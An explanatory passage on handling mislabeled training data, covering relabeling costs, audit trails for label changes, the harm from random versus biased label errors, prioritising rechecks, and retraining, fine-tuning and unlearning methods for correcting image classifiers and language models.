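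Removing records can make a model worse. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) replaced 30% of CIFAR-10's training images with images from outside its categories and gave these random labels. A model trained on the whole mixture scored 95.1%, while one trained after the outside images were removed scored 93.8%. De Santana and Cordeiro suggest that those images still helped the model learn visual features. Their related results look inconsistent, though. In two other tests, retraining should have used about 20,000 correctly labeled images, yet accuracy was 91.0% in one and 75.6% in the other. On RVL-CDIP, by contrast, removing images that didn't belong was part of a cleanup that raised accuracy.

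Reducing a record's weight means multiplying its loss by a number below 1 during training. With a weight of 0.2, a loss of 2.3 counts as 0.46. This works poorly for systematic errors, because fifty identical mistakes with a weight of 0.2 still count as much as ten at full weight.

Hasty relabeling can make a dataset worse. For each object, the fastest method that Penquitt and colleagues tried asked 11 people only whether it was a pedestrian. This took about 38 seconds per object and introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for a soft label was 41 percentage points wide on average, so chance often put an object on the wrong side of the cutoff. The researchers counted these errors against their most careful labels, which took about 125 seconds each.

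### Correcting only what a model flags

Suppose models A and B are tied on a test of 1,000 pages, 80 of which have wrong labels. On each of those 80, each model gives either the right label or the clerk's wrong one. Each is right on 40, including 20 that both get right. An archivist who checks only the pages where A disagrees with the label will correct the 40 that A got right, which raises A's score by 40 pages. B gains the 20 pages where it was also right but loses the 20 where it had matched the clerk, so its score stays the same. A now leads by four percentage points, although correcting all 80 labels would have left the two models tied.

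In training data, the same habit of accepting suggestions can make a common error universal. The classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP classified every placeholder page as an advertisement. If a reviewer accepted that suggestion for the placeholders with other labels, all of them would have the same wrong label, and later comparisons with these classifiers would not flag any of them.

An auditor can reduce this bias by hiding the model's suggestion from the reviewer, using different kinds of models, and checking a random sample of unflagged records. When a flagged record reveals a bad rule, the auditor should correct the rule and apply it to every matching record, flagged or not.

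### A correction that others can trace

The firm could keep an audit trail for its labels, as clinical trials do for their data:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Page identifier | P-000412 |
| Old label | letter |
| New label | invoice |
| Reason | Invoice on headed paper, rule 3 of the written definitions |
| Changed by | A. Berg, archivist |
| Date | March 4, 2026 |
| First version with the change | 2.1 |

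The identifier has to stay with the page permanently. A row number won't work, because deleting one row renumbers every row after it. A fingerprint of the file's contents lets people recognize exact copies, but resizing or cropping an image changes its fingerprint. Builders of derivative datasets should therefore keep the original identifiers.

The publisher should give each release a version number, never alter a release silently, and keep old releases available so that others can reproduce earlier results. The log should list each removed page and the reason for its removal, because otherwise someone who merges in an old copy may restore the page.

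Recording the reason makes a correction reversible. About 950 of RVL-CDIP's invoice labels are wrong under the rule that checks belong in "budget". If the maintainers later dropped that rule, they could search the log for it and restore all the old labels at once.

Holders of derivatives need a notice and a file of changes that lists the affected identifiers. A publisher rarely knows everyone who holds a copy, so the notice should also appear on the dataset's public page. Copying the new labels may not be enough. For example, someone who holds a collection of letters taken from the firm's archive should remove page P-000412 rather than relabel it, and someone who built a test by filtering should run the filter again. Developers should also record which version they trained each model on, so they can tell which models learned from the bad label.

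### How much do wrong labels harm a model?

The harm depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested 22 classifiers on 15 tables of 2,220 to about 4 million rows each. The models had to predict a yes/no label, such as whether a person has hypertension. The researchers focused on two kinds of planted error. Random errors reversed 5% to 50% of the labels, regardless of the record. Biased errors reversed labels only within one group, such as people in poverty, and mostly in one direction. The error rate was 30% within that group, so 5.7% to 10% of all labels in a dataset were wrong, about 7% on average.

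The table shows how random errors affected five of the models. The scores are AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No planted errors | 10–20% random errors | 30–40% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 84.0% | 81.9% | 78.8% |
| Robust-GBDT | 83.0% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| FT Transformer | 82.4% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
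| ResNet | 81.0% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| SVM | 78.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |

Accuracy held up even better for the strongest models. Robust-GBDT's fell only from 85.4% to 84.3% with 30–40% random errors.

Biased errors did far more damage per wrong label than random ones. Biased errors in about 7% of labels lowered ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average. According to the table, random errors lowered it by about 1% when they affected 10–20% of labels, and by about 5% when they affected 30–40%. When Jackson and colleagues introduced both kinds at equal overall rates in the hypertension data, CatBoost's accuracy also fell faster with the biased errors.

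Overall accuracy can hide a loss of fairness. On a dataset about unemployment, the models stayed at about 97% accuracy, but many became much less fair. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the share of unemployment cases found differed between racial groups by about 16 percentage points at first and by 79 afterward. Only 3–4% of the records are cases of unemployment, so a model that never predicted unemployment would also be right about 96% of the time.

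However, an error rate below 10% isn't always small. About 1.2% of the records in the sepsis dataset are positive, so an error that wrongly labels 5.7% of the records positive creates almost five false positives for each real one. The errors were also artificial, and the researchers chose which groups they affected. In RVL-CDIP, where the errors are real, models trained on the original labels missed most handwritten pages.

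Switching to a different model can limit the harm but not remove it. FT Transformer lost a third less AUC to biased errors than XGBoost did, but its results varied more with its settings. Models designed to be fair helped only when their constraints covered the affected group. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking a sample of labels from each sensitive group. They also cite research in which many automatic repair programs introduced more errors than they fixed.

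### Choosing what to recheck

An archivist who can't recheck every page has to decide which ones to read and how many times. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* defines the goal as getting the most correct labels from a fixed number of readings. Its priority score is higher for labels that are more likely to be wrong and lower for difficult records, since people may disagree about those and use up several readings. Suppose one page has a 60% chance of being mislabeled and needs one reading, while another has a 90% chance but needs five. The expected number of corrections per reading is 0.6 for the first page and 0.18 for the second. In simulations with photographs and chest X-rays, the method needed far fewer readings than choosing records at random.

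Simpler methods start with the records on which a model does worst. For *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos*, researchers copied each video's labels to all its frames, which multiplied the existing errors. They then trained a group of models on these labels and selected the 24,997 frames with the highest error for people to check. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) combines crowd workers' labels with a small number from pathologists, who label only the most informative images. A model trained on the pathologists' labels then helps to correct the rest.

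These scores count every correction equally. Given the damage biased errors do, the archivist might prioritize a suspected bad rule over a larger number of scattered mistakes.

When several experts aren't available, one person can check the same record more than once. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that this can reduce errors about as much as hiring several annotators. If a person mislabels 10% of records and each reading is independent, the chance of three wrong readings in a row is 0.1%. Rechecking works for slips, but not for systematic errors, which the same person will probably repeat.

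### Retraining or repairing the model

Retraining from scratch is the most direct way to make a model follow a correction, but it takes nearly as much computation as the original training. Fine-tuning takes less because it only trains the existing model for a few more passes on good data. Unlearning methods try to undo what a model learned from particular records. De Santana and Cordeiro compared these approaches on Food-101N, a set of about 310,000 photographs of dishes with an estimated 20% of labels wrong. They used the dataset's own list of bad records and did not replace the wrong labels with correct ones.

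| Method | What it does | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Uses all the records | 71.3% | 703 |
| Retraining | Starts again without the bad records | 74.2% | 422 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the good records | 72.8% | 36 |
| Random relabeling | Also gives the bad records random labels | 73.1% | 41 |
| Gradient ascent | Pushes the model away from the bad labels | 71.2% | 9 |

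Random relabeling breaks the link the model has memorized between an image and its wrong label. Here it achieved 62% of the improvement from retraining in a tenth of the time. The researchers ran each method only once on this dataset, so the small difference between random relabeling and fine-tuning may be due to chance.

All of these tests used ResNet-18, a small model, so the savings on large models are an extrapolation. None of the tests covered a list of bad records that includes correct ones, which is a serious gap because around half of the labels that confident learning flags can be correct.

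Sometimes the training data are no longer available. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, proposed a method for this case. They train the model briefly on new images with deliberately wrong labels, record how its internal numbers (its weights) change, and then move the original weights the opposite way:

corrected weights = original weights − α × (weights after bad training − original weights)

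The number α sets the size of the correction. If a weight rises from 2.0 to 2.3 during the bad training and α is 1, the corrected weight is 1.7.

The method worked much better on a model already trained on a large collection of other images. With 40% random label errors in CIFAR-10, correction raised such a model's accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, closing 87% of the gap to the 98.5% reached by a model trained only on the correct labels. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, correction closed only 21% of the corresponding gap.

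On Clothing1M, a dataset with real labeling errors, the method used 1,000 deliberately mislabeled images and raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labeled images raised it to 71.6%. A developer who can get 1,000 reliable labels should probably try fine-tuning on them first.

### When only some of the bad records are known

Much of the early research on unlearning was about privacy. If somebody asks a company to delete their photograph, the company knows which record to remove, and the record may be perfectly accurate. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues explain that correcting errors is a different problem. Removing a wrong record should improve the model, and the developer has usually found only some of the wrong records. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define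 the two goals by the model each should produce:

privacy goal = a model trained without the listed records

correction goal = a model trained without any record that has the fault, listed or not

The goals coincide only when the list is complete. If the archivist finds 25 of the firm's 50 mislabeled headed invoices and the developer retrains without those 25, the new model still learns from the other 25.

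Goel and colleagues planted two kinds of error in training data to test whether retraining a model without the errors they had identified would correct it. In one test, they put a small white mark on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and gave those 500 images the same label. The model learned to give that label to any image with the mark. Retraining made no difference until the researchers had identified at least 80% of the bad images. In the other test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the errors.

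Selective Synaptic Dampening is an unlearning method that weakens the parts of a model most associated with the bad records. It removed the effect of the mark when only 10% of the bad images were known, but it lowered accuracy on other images by about nine points on average and did not help with the cats and dogs.

In the marked images, as in the firm's headed invoices, one visible feature goes with a wrong label. A few examples left uncorrected can be enough to teach a model that kind of rule. A random error mostly affects the model's answer for its own record, so finding only some of them still helps. When de Santana and Cordeiro planted random errors, accuracy rose steadily as the share they identified went from 25% to 100%.

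Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, designed a method for both situations. They add spare capacity to the model and push its original part away from the known bad labels. They then continue training on all the data, but route the known bad records through a shared path in the spare part, which tends to absorb similar undiscovered errors. Finally, they discard the spare part. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 planted errors, which were random mistakes, swaps between two classes or marked images. The table averages the results over these three kinds, with 10% to 100% of the errors known.

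| Method | Bad records the model now classifies correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without known errors | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

These results come from small image models, and it isn't clear how well the method would work on a large language model. *Position* (2026) reports a 2025 study in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of deliberately corrupted data, even though the list contained only corrupted records. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that a record's influence can survive unlearning, and even retraining, when similar records stay in the training data.

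When an error has a recognizable pattern, completing the list may be easier than improving the unlearning method. The firm could search its archive for letterheads and recheck every page it finds.

The developer should then test the model on the affected kind of record, as well as on everything else. If headed invoices are 5% of the pages, a model that still gets half of them wrong loses only 2.5 points of overall accuracy, which is easy to miss.

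### Replacing a false fact in a language model

Deleting a document from a search index doesn't remove anything the model learned in training, and making a language model forget a falsehood doesn't guarantee that it will give the right answer. *RESTOR* (2024) tests forgetting and recovering the right answer separately. The researchers take models that have learned false facts about people or things, apply an unlearning method, and check whether the models return to what they knew before. The methods did better when the researchers isolated the false facts in the documents to be unlearned, because unrelated text around a fact could interfere.

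When the right fact is known, a developer can also try model editing, which changes a model so that it gives a new answer. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an edit has to work for other wordings of the same question without changing the model's answers about unrelated facts. A developer who corrects the record-keeping period in the French directive should therefore ask the model about that period in several ways, and about other periods that have not changed.
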